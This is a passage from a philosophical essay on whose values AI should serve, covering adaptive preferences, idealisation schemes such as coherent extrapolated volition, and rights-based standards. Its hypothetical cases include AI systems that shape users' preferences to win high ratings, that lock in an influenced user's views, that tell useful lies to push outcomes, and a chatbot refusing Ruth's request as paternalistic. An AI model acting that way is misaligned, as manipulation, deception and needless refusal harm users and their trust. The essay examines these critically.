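| 2 | Present job, no frustration | Home, occasional beatings |
| 3 | Present job, frustration | No home, no beatings |

Jayamma could not get her first choice, so she took her second and did not waste energy on being upset. Vasanti wrongly believed that her first choice was unavailable too, and she left when she found out that her own family would take her back. For Baber, a person prefers something if she would be disposed to choose it knowing the relevant facts, whether or not she longs for it. A dieter who no longer craves cheese still prefers it to tofu, because she would eat it if it stopped making her fat. On this account, satisfying preferences gives a reason to improve the women's lives, because Jayamma ranks a better job above the one she has.

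Baber contrasts the women with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, some of whom became attached to their captors and turned down help from the government. Their preferences had changed, since they did not take the chance to escape. This suggests a test for the factory. If the owner stopped dismissing organisers and the workers promptly formed a union, their preferences had never changed. If they didn't form one, even though they knew that organising was now safe, their preferences probably had changed.

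Baber's evidence is weaker than her argument. She is reinterpreting Nussbaum's stories, and a woman who accepts a better job when someone offers it might have wanted it all along or might have changed her mind on hearing of it. But if Baber is right, her defense of people's preferences means that their choices are not a reliable record of what they prefer, and an AI system that learned from what Jayamma did would wrongly conclude that she was content with working at the kiln.

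Asking people may not solve this. Baber cites surveys in which 44% of Nigerian women in 2003, and 21% in 2013, said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. The surveys asked for the women's own values, but she suspects that many of them reported the local norm instead. A developer that wanted the kind of preference Baber means would have to tell people what is possible and then ask them about options they don't have, and someone would have to choose what to tell them.

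Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. For example, someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted, and few people would discount her enthusiasm. A woman resigned to beatings has adapted too, but the beatings would be just as bad if she had never objected to them. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptive preferences are irrational because the person has made a specific error in reasoning. Even if Dorsey is right, the argument about wealth and power does not need the concept of adaptive preferences, because the objection in its sixth premise is to an unfair advantage, not to adaptation.

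### Prisoners, dupes and people who bargain

Calling the values of poor or oppressed people distorted can also be insulting. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) describes two stereotypes that she thinks recur in Western discussions of non-Western women. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she accepts everything her culture tells her. Narayan compares both with the Pirzada women, who belong to a Muslim community in Delhi, live in seclusion and veil outdoors.

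These women complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has cut short their education, and call themselves frogs in a well. Many also regard the burqa as part of who they are. Others say they can wear it over old clothes when they go out in a hurry, or slip off to the cinema in it and pass their husbands unrecognised. Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy. Each woman is choosing a bundle of things, some of which she wants and some of which she doesn't, because she lacks the power to choose only the ones she wants.

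Narayan concludes that a state should respect a normal adult's choice, even one made under heavy social pressure, unless someone has literally coerced her. She asks those who would ban the veil for women's own good to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and scrubbing their faces. But she welcomes policies that give women more education, work and legal protection, because these widen women's options without overriding their choices.

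The philosopher Serene Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, explains how a well-meant theory can lead to the insult. People generally defer to someone's judgment about her own life because they regard her as autonomous. If a theory defines autonomy as requiring some freedom from oppression, it counts oppressed people as less autonomous and so gives others less reason to listen to them. Khader gives the example of girls who leave school early to marry. Outsiders who blame low aspirations may overlook violence at the school, or may not see that marriage offers more security than a diploma. Some programmes have made things worse by denying microcredit to girls who left.

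This is a strong objection to a developer that discounts poor people's answers because it thinks the rich have fooled them. It has less force against the whole argument about wealth and power, because that argument applies to the managers and the developer's staff as much as to the workers. Khader herself thinks that feminists should criticise oppression, and that they can do so by criticising the options people face instead of their minds. Narayan's bundles also give a developer a reason not to take choices at face value, since a record that a woman veils would not show which parts of the bundle she would drop if she could.

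### Preferences about other people

These defences seem to weaken some of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences, described earlier. Baber has an answer to the objection about adaptation, at least where people would take a better option if they had one. Gabriel also points out that people may be mistaken about what is right, but a defender can reply that people can have the authority to decide without being correct.

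Preferences about how others should live are harder to accommodate. Suppose 60 of the town's adults want the chatbot to refuse all questions about divorce, and the other 40 want to be able to ask. If every preference counts equally, the 60 win and control what their neighbours can read. Someone who defends the view out of respect for persons would find this hard to accept. One solution is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, but that is a moral principle that would hold even in a town where most people rejected it. It also would not settle the dispute about the union, because a worker cannot have a unionised workplace unless his colleagues have one too.

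### Willingness to pay as a hidden weight

People often express their preferences to companies by paying. Hayek's defence of consumers leaves each free to choose among the offers, but it doesn't give them equal influence over what producers offer. A company that follows willingness to pay gives more weight to people with more money, even if it doesn't intend to favour them.

A pro-market critique of Galbraith in the Mises Institute's *Articles of Interest* accepts that $100 matters less to a person with $10,000 than it would if he had $5,000. A common way to model this is to suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If a feature of an AI system adds *b* to the satisfaction of someone with income *y*, the most she would pay for it, *w*, is the amount that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

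$$\ln(y - w) + b = \ln y \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = y\,(1 - e^{-b}) \approx b\,y$$

Suppose a company can afford to build only one of two features. A poorer customer wants help appealing against a refused benefit claim, and a richer one wants help planning holidays.

| | Poorer buyer | Richer buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain in satisfaction, *b* | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Most they would pay | $199 | $400 |

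The holiday planner brings in twice as much money but does a fifth as much good. For small gains, people will pay roughly the gain multiplied by their income, so the richer buyer counts ten times as much as the poorer one. Suppose the factory town's managers earned eight times as much as the workers, and everyone felt equally strongly. A company that sold its answers to the highest bidders would then give each manager eight votes, the same number that matched the effect of the owner's campaign.

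The calculation compares one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists refuse to do, and a different curve would give a different weight. But a company that rejects such comparisons has no grounds for saying that its prices count everyone equally. The revenue from charging pays for building the system, and a feature built for the rich may later become cheap.

If developers succeed in making AI do what its users want, the effect will resemble a large rise in income, and people will probably spend it much as they spend their incomes now, mostly on themselves. Gifts and charity make up about 3% of a typical American household's spending, according to 2019 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People might become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, though people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger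 share. Many people who say they dislike animal suffering still buy meat. An AI system that learned from their purchases would serve their appetite for meat but not their concern for animals, so it would fail to serve even the values they now have.

A developer can avoid giving richer people's values more weight by asking people what they value and counting each person's answer once. But those answers would still reflect the influence of the owner's campaign.

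## The view that AI should serve the values people would hold under fairer conditions

To remove the effects of the owner's campaign, a developer could count the answers people in the town would give if they knew the facts, had time to think and had nothing to fear from the owner. Philosophers call this idealisation. The AI would still serve what people want, so the developer would not be imposing a theory of the good life on them, but whoever had influenced their answers would no longer determine the result.

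Idealisation would not simply restore the opinions people held before the campaign, because an owner who misleads people about a union can still be right that it would harm them. Suppose again that the owner misled 14 of the 28 converts and the other 14 learned something true. Correcting the falsehoods would raise support for a union from 30% to 44%. But those 44 supporters would also learn what the other 14 converts had learned, and if that turned half of them against the union, support would fall to 22%.

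### Informed preferences

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological version of idealisation in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind while nobody pressures or rewards him. Brandt expected this process to weaken desires that people had merely picked up from those around them, and desires that early deprivation had exaggerated. Both kinds can result from other people's power. But some desires are so ingrained that no amount of information would remove them, and Brandt accepted that his definition makes these rational. Thorough indoctrination is therefore more likely than half-hearted indoctrination to produce desires that pass his test.

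In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton treated the idealised person as an adviser to the actual one. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk for comfort, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, someone who knew everything would not need a library, but could still advise her uninformed self to join one.

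The same feature makes the adviser cautious about power. A worker who could not be fired might join a union at once, yet still advise his real self, whom the owner could fire tomorrow, to keep quiet. An AI that followed this advice would help him get by under the owner. To remove the owner's influence, the developer would have to idealise the worker's situation as well as his knowledge.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

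In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealisation to the whole of humanity to propose what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should be built to do. He starts with the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, even though he chose A. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they were better placed to judge.

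Coherent extrapolated volition starts with everyone alive and gives the programmers no extra votes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online reference entry, keeps that starting point and recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that followed that person's own extrapolated wishes, but decided against starting that way because the programmers would have to settle permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another.

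The AI then models how these people would change in four respects. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked in the boxes. They would think faster, and so notice better ways to get what they want. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI sets aside his wish to kill. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", because people normally develop their views in company, which a model of each person alone would miss.

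The AI would combine the results by looking for wishes that many extrapolated people share. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing about a specific future. The AI would leave options open where people's future wishes were unpredictable. Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided they probably did not belong in the first version of the procedure, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' initial design with a better one.

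These steps deal unevenly with the effects of power. Extra knowledge would undo the owner's lies. But an owner who can influence workers' values can also change who they wish to be, so the third step could strengthen his influence. For example, a worker who has come to admire loyalty to the firm may wish he were more loyal. In the fourth step, people persuade one another. Yudkowsky allows that the procedure might exclude some bad influences, but he does not require it to prevent the owner from being more persuasive than his employees. The original weighting rules also favoured people with a "more settled philosophy", so managers who remained sure of themselves would count for more than workers who remained torn.

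### Self-determination as the test

Nora Ammann considers how a value arose rather than whether an improved person would keep it. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, but Ammann distinguishes the two cases by how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing him videos about it, and Ammann considers his change partly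 legitimate.

Suppose a woman named Ruth grew up in a house where girls waited on their brothers. Her parents took her out of school at fourteen and taught her that a good wife obeys. At forty she believes it. She knows that other women live differently, has thought about it, and wishes she were more patient with her husband.

Ruth's deference passes most tests that rely on what she now endorses. She approves of it on reflection, which was Bruckner's test. It may well survive Brandt's therapy, because she isn't mistaken about any plain fact. Yudkowsky's third step might make her even more obedient, because she wishes she were. But her upbringing gave her both the deference and the standards by which she approves of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into new values could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

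According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a pill that changed what you think is right would not change what is right. If a pill would make you approve of murder, you should judge it by the values you hold before taking it. This principle protects people against future tampering, but not against tampering that has already happened. Ruth in effect took the pill at five, so the AI would extrapolate from the values it gave her.

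Ammann's test identifies a fault in Ruth's upbringing that the other tests miss, which is that she had no say in it and her parents would have punished her for resisting. But no child chooses her upbringing, even one whose parents teach her to speak her mind, and Ammann names parenting and education as cases that her account has yet to resolve. One could instead judge an upbringing by what it leaves the adult able to do, such as earn a living, hear other views and change her mind without losing her home. Ruth's upbringing does badly by that standard, and so would one that trained a girl to despise every traditional marriage and cut her off from anyone who had one. But an AI that finds a value arose illegitimately still has no substitute for it, because nobody can deduce from the faults in Ruth's upbringing what she would have valued otherwise.

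The second half of Ammann's principle also matters for Ruth. An assistant that learned her values at forty and served them faithfully could hold her back if she began to doubt them at forty-five. Ammann is especially concerned about values written down in a simplified form, such as a score, because people stop noticing what the score leaves out, and a capable AI will pursue it more single-mindedly than a person would.

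### Which version of a person does the judging

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematical form. A standard training method gives an AI a fixed reward function, $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which scores each action $a_t$ that takes the world from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the AI's own actions can alter. The AI then maximises

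$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

over *H* steps, and someone has to decide whose θ to use, because the same action can get a different score from the same person at different times.

Their main example is Bob. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores being shown them at −100, and influenced Bob at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way. Over ten steps, the policy of always showing him conspiracy theories gets these totals:

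| Which Bob does the scoring | Bob starts out natural | Bob starts out influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | +1,000 |

If Bob starts out natural, only his original self objects, but if he starts out influenced, all three methods recommend continuing. An AI that always used the scores Bob held at the start, when he was already influenced, would pull him back if he happened to recover, whatever he then said he wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences might not help, because he would express the same ones again while he remained influenced.

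A developer who surveys the factory town after the owner's campaign falls in the right-hand column. Current methods also implicitly rely on one version of the person. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to scoring by the final self, because raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or misled them. They liken recommender systems that maximise clicks to scoring at each step.

Idealisation adds another standard for judging what an AI does. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward", in which a single θ, chosen as the correct one, is used to score everything. That θ could give the conspiracy theories a low score even in the right-hand column, but the mathematics can't show which θ is correct. The same numbers would fit a boy who hates reading lessons until he can read and is then glad of them, and in that case most people would side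 with his later view. Even a good choice of θ may not settle matters. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate the life, so an AI that served his ambition would turn him into someone who rejected it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they devised, lets the AI act only if every version of the person would do at least as well, by that version's own standards, as they would if the AI did nothing. Only inaction qualifies in Bob's case, and the same would often be true in Ruth's. Her present self would reject anything that made her less obedient, and a more independent Ruth would reject anything that made her more obedient, so the AI would often leave her as obedient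 as her parents raised her to be.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this work in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers, which are passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. In their view, an AI may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints. It should avoid increasing conflict between the layers, leave the person able to endorse the outcome afterwards, limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

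Some of these constraints would do little for Ruth. Her layers hardly conflict, because she wants, plans and believes the same thing. If she began to have doubts, the layers would conflict, and an AI told to limit conflict might talk her out of the doubts. The endorsement constraint relies on the judgement of the person after their values have changed, and in Bob's case that later self was the judge most easily satisfied with his conversion. The last constraint suits Ruth better, because it would favour helping her earn money or finish school without first deciding whether obedience is good.

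The limit on influence requires a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran define as the preferences the person would have had under some other policy, such as minimal intervention by the AI. At each time *t* the AI must satisfy

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq \delta_{\max}$$

where *d* measures the distance between the preferences expected under the AI's policy π and those expected under the baseline π₀, and δ is the largest gap allowed. Suppose that without the AI the owner's campaign would reduce support for the union to 30%, and that the limit is 10 percentage points. An assistant that gave workers accurate information and kept support at 44% would break the rule. One that repeated the owner's leaflets and left support at 30% would register no influence at all. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the problem. They write that a no-intervention baseline is not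 enough where people's preferences already encode structural harm such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be needed. They leave open who should choose another baseline, and how.

### Where reflection would lead

Ruth's case gives some reason for hope, because few upbringings are completely consistent. She may also believe that parents should treat their children equally, and if she thought for longer she might ask why her daughter gets less than her sons. Yudkowsky relies on beliefs of this kind. When someone complains that other people are too rotten for their wishes to be worth extrapolating, he replies that the complaint depends on an idea of something better, which a human mind produced and the AI could therefore find. People often have what they need to criticise the norms they grew up with. Societies that kept slaves, for example, also produced abolitionists. This is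 the best answer to the objection that idealisation starts from values formed under unequal conditions.

But Ruth could also resolve the conflict by deciding that she had been too soft about her daughter. Her decision may depend on the order in which she encounters ideas, so the same information could lead her to different values. Suppose she reads two books, a memoir by a woman who left her marriage and a religious defence of obedience. If she reads the memoir first, she may see the defence as an excuse for husbands, but if she reads the defence first, she may see the memoir as a warning against pride.

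Carlsmith thinks such differences could persist however much a person knew, because facts don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things one cares about. He also doesn't find it obvious that he should obey a much better-informed version of himself. He imagines a version with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms he would understand. It might have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. He could choose an idealisation procedure using his present attitudes, but then he couldn't correct a mistake in them. To use his idealised attitudes instead, he would already have to know which idealisation to use.

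He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers, each of whom a person may trust or ignore. That is sensible for an individual, but less useful for an AI that has to act. Different idealisation procedures might agree on a good deal, since hardly any would lead someone to devote his life to eating bricks. But Yudkowsky's AI would hold back where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, so Ruth's husband would go on making the decisions in their house.

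Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, doubts that most people would use extra time and knowledge to improve their values. He thinks researchers imagine that everyone is like a moral philosopher who suspects he is confused and is eager to reason his way out. Dai draws on *The Status Game* by the journalist Will Storr, who argues that people mostly use morality to win standing in their group and then experience the group's rules as facts. Storr cites a US study in which only 31 of 11,672 organ donations were anonymous. This is weak evidence, because a living donor usually gives to a relative or friend, who would know anyway, but the broader worry doesn't depend on it. If people compete for status by displaying virtue, helping them think faster and know more could make them better competitors, and people who already have high status would still have the most influence over what counts as virtue.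 Veblen described a similar process in his account of manners.

One reader answered Dai that people's real values are largely genetic, and that people hide them behind moral display for strategic reasons. If so, idealisation could uncover those values. But this is hard to reconcile with the experiment Bowles reported, in which a few hours of assigned tasks changed people's views about the individual and society. Others replied that philosophers also play a status game, in a group that rewards cleverness. Dai agreed, which extends his worry to the people most likely to design the idealisation procedure.

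### Who runs the procedure, and what counts as fair

Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' choices may have an enormous effect, because they must write the first version before humanity's extrapolated wishes can revise it. As a safeguard, he looks for a procedure that even enemies could recommend to one another. If terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake, he would advise them to include everyone and to extrapolate beyond their present views. He thinks they would give him the same advice.

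He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would see the predicted result and approve or veto it. But the judge could block a real moral improvement. Even most American abolitionists in 1800 might have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been able to inspect the America of 2000. Without a judge, though, everybody would have to trust the programmers' design.

Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between people is much stricter. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition despite his protests. Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence because it could extrapolate far more reliably than people can. Berlin's rulers, who claimed to know what their subjects' real selves wanted, would also have claimed this exemption. Nobody can yet carry out the full extrapolation or check someone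 else's, so a company that overruled its users today in the name of their better selves would be in the politician's position. It could still, for example, give a worker accurate information about the union and then accept his answer. That would undo some of the owner's deception, but it wouldn't change any loyalty or resignation that didn't depend on a false belief.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a more basic objection. They doubt that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough, and they trace people's sense of what is appropriate to the conventions and sanctions of their groups. If institutions produce values in this way, Ruth has no wishes from before society for an AI to recover. Removing the influence of her family, church and village would also remove most of what she uses to judge anything, including whatever might lead her to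 object to obedience.

Someone who favours idealisation can accept this and ask instead what Ruth would value if she had grown up in a different society, where nobody could punish her for disagreeing and she had as much schooling as her brothers. This test requires fairer influences rather than none at all. But somebody must first decide which influences are fair, and Ruth, her husband and the factory's owner would give different answers. If the AI takes the answer from their present values, the influences that shaped those values will shape the answer too. If it works out what they would say under fairer conditions, it must already know which conditions are fair enough. The remaining option is to adopt a standard of fairness that does not depend on what any of them prefers.

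## The view that AI should follow standards independent of preferences

On this view, an AI system should promote or protect goods such as health, education and safety from violence, which matter just as much when someone has persuaded people not to care about them. It would be good for Ruth to finish school, for example, even though her parents taught her not to want to. *Justice After Identity* (2026) still treats what people want as evidence for alignment, but not as the final standard.

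### What people are able to do and be

Sen's capability approach is the best-known theory of this sort. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. A functioning is a capability that someone has realised. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, but only the person fasting has the capability to eat.

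Sen's point about adaptation is a reason not to judge how well people are doing by how satisfied they are. He also rejects judging it by their resources, because people need different amounts to achieve the same things. Someone in a wheelchair needs more money to get around, and where tradition keeps girls from studying, teaching a girl to read usually costs more than teaching a boy.

Sen thinks the public should decide through debate which capabilities matter most. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) replies that a theory of justice must specify which ones matter most, because freedoms conflict. When rich people are free to make large campaign donations, for example, other people's votes have less influence. She lists ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, thought and imagination, emotional attachment,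 practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with nature, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each and cannot make up for a shortfall in one with more of another.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum argues that when a society chooses its basic principles, a habitual preference not to have something on the list should not count, but an equally habitual preference to have it should. Ruth's parents taught her to do without school, and another girl's parents taught her to love it. Only the second girl's preference counts, because Nussbaum judges what each girl wants rather than how she came to want it. Nussbaum doesn't object to people adapting their preferences as such. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks people are usually right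 to drop such hopes. She objects in Ruth's case because Ruth gave up something she was entitled to.

Society therefore owes Ruth the chance to finish school, but she need not take it, because Nussbaum's goal is capability, not functioning. The list also includes freedom of association, so the factory workers' ability to form a union gets the same protection whether 30% or 58% of the town wants one. The owner's campaign can still affect whether they form one.

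Nussbaum gives people's wishes a supporting role in justifying her list. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water, and who had apparently never been angry about it. After a government programme raised the subject, they began demanding water, electricity and a health visitor. She argues that people who gain literacy, health or political liberty don't want to go back, which suggests that the list is right. But Bob, in the earlier example, didn't want to give up his conspiracy theories either. Nussbaum answers that the women were better informed and less afraid, and that culture can weaken desires for food, health and security but cannot remove them. Her answer is more convincing for clean water than for political participation.

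### Human rights as a thinner standard

A developer could instead rely on human rights, which cover less of what makes a life go well. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to education and to join a trade union, for example, but human rights include nothing about emotional attachment or a relationship with nature. Most governments have already accepted human rights in treaties, though, so the developer would not have to defend a philosopher's account of dignity. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, point out that human rights law has force regardless of what any population says it prefers.

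Human rights law places duties mainly on states, which must respect rights, protect people from violations by others, and provide what the rights require. Nonbinding United Nations principles also call on businesses, including software developers, to respect human rights. Human rights law may therefore oblige Ruth's government to offer her schooling without settling whether a chatbot should mention it to her.

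AI systems may also apply the standard badly. Thais and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on the right to water, and the models scored roughly 50% to 57%. On questions with fixed answers, they did worst at recognising that someone had violated an obligation. Newer models may do better. Faults in the questions may also explain some of the errors, since the experts who checked them gave average accuracy ratings between 63% and 91%.

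*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven mostly older models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and scored each model's endorsement of the restriction from 1 to 5. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, which include education and trade unions, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. GPT-3.5's average score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority also changed its answers considerably. So even if a developer adopts a standard that doesn't depend on preferences, the AI's answers could still depend on the user's language and instructions.

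### Ruth's letter

Suppose a college offers Ruth a free place to finish her schooling. Her husband thinks a wife belongs at home, and she agrees. She asks a chatbot to write a letter turning the place down.

If a chatbot aims only to satisfy her, it writes a gracious letter, and she gives it a high rating. She would have given the same rating if the chatbot had spent the previous year praising obedient wives. As Kanwal and Tran argue, an AI's success at satisfying expressed preferences does not show whether it respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want.

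If a chatbot refuses and tells her that her choice reflects her oppression, it treats her as the dupe in the stereotype Narayan describes. The refusal gives her no new opportunity. She can write the letter herself, and she has less reason to come back if she later has doubts. Refusing also fits badly with Nussbaum's list, which includes being able to plan one's own life.

The chatbot could instead write the letter, mention that Ruth could ask the college to hold her place for a year, and ask whether cost or travel is a problem. If she said no, it would drop the subject. This comes closest to what the capability approach recommends, because Ruth still makes the decision and knows more about her options. It still isn't neutral, because someone decided which option the chatbot would mention. If it brought up the college every week, it would be running a campaign, as the factory's owner did.

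Even a single suggestion can be based on a misreading of Ruth's situation. She may be making the best of bad circumstances, as Baber thought Jayamma was, perhaps by giving up school to keep her home. Khader also warns outsiders against mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. If Ruth's husband reads her messages, a line about holding the place could put her in danger.

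Ruth may also turn the college down even when she knows all her options. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination after getting loans, and explains this by their need for social recognition. Obedience may earn Ruth respect from her neighbours that a diploma would not, and a chatbot that tells her about a course can't change what they admire.

### Aligning AI to aspirations

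Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a different standard. They argue that values and institutions reinforce each other. Where officials take bribes, for example, it makes sense to pay them, and once people think of bribery as normal, reform becomes harder. An AI aligned with the preferences of such a society would strengthen the values that keep its institutions corrupt. Their argument is close to the one about wealth and power, but they think it holds whether the values came from an elite, geography or tradition.

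Some of their evidence doesn't show what people value. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still hate that it's true. Figures like this support their claim that behaviour is a poor guide for AI, but not their claim that human values are the problem.

Instead of preferences, they propose a "floor" that applies everywhere. An AI should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it may adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements about values. They make honesty a fixed limit because an AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. A chatbot rewarded for each woman who finished school might falsely tell Ruth that the college would fine her for withdrawing. The floor forbids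 this, which is an advantage over only promoting good outcomes.

But the floor gives little guidance on Ruth's request. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal, so a competent chatbot would write an excellent refusal for her, with nothing false or illegal in it. They say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark and "must be aggregated". If aggregation is the only way to settle such questions, Ruth's case again depends on the preferences they distrust.

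They also suggest that the floor keeps an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but it's hard to see how. Lawfulness, as they define it, concerns whether authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, not what the rules contain. A law that barred every girl from school could meet that standard. To condemn it, a developer would need a principle such as equal access to education, which is on Nussbaum's list but isn't part of the floor.

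Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as objective about means, not ends, because accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. That includes the factory owner's goals. Kazeev and Phan reply that people who exploit others depend on secrecy, manipulated facts and selective enforcement, so an honest AI would hurt exploiters more than it helped them. This is plausible for bribery. In the factory town, an honest AI would help the workers whom the owner had misled, but not those who had lost hope. It could also write more leaflets for the owner, provided they were true.

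The floor is also not wholly independent of preferences, since part of its defence is that people who think about it want AI to be accurate and honest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset, finds that the demand for truthfulness looks universal, but that people have different ideas about what counts as knowledge. Kazeev and Phan can answer that a forecast turns out right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. That settles disputes about the weather, but not a dispute between Ruth's minister and her doctor over who has authority on how a wife should live.

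### The power of whoever writes the standard

The people who write such standards usually have power themselves. Nussbaum is a professor at a leading American university. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises her for paying too little attention to unequal power. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. An AI company would also have to decide which standard to use and how to interpret it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says that companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience.

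Nussbaum's own account of how her list changed gives this objection some support, since a different group would have written a different list. She originally gave property rights little emphasis, partly because in American law schools she constantly heard people use them to attack redistribution. She changed her mind after Indian women told her how much they wanted land in their own names. Scandinavian participants got nature added to the list, though some South Asians thought this a romantic indulgence when people were suffering.

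However, anyone can read a published list and argue with it, as the Indian women in effect did, while nobody could tell from the factory town's ratings that the owner had run a campaign. People without power have also used universal standards against the powerful. Nussbaum cites Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote from a British prison that Indians had come to accept being servants in their own country, and who appealed to inalienable rights when he demanded independence.

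Khader responds by leaving as little as possible for whoever writes the standard to decide. She starts with a deliberately vague idea of basic flourishing and asks outsiders to work out its content with the people concerned. She thinks that people in bad conditions usually still want some of the things that are good for them, even if they don't want others, so the conversation can build on those. Ruth, for example, may want her daughter to finish school.

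But these conversations can reproduce the problem. Robeyns warns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that a group that has learned to expect little may leave off its list whatever it thinks it cannot have. Khader's minimal idea of flourishing guards against that, but someone has to define that minimum. She also admits that people who really don't prefer to flourish are hard cases for her account. And an AI company would hold these conversations with millions of people separately, so Ruth would not know what it had suggested to her neighbours.

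Nussbaum argues that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept her list as a basis for politics, each for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. She keeps the list general so that countries can interpret it differently, and accepts, for example, that Germany may restrict speech more than the United States does. If people did agree on the list, it would no longer represent only Nussbaum's view.

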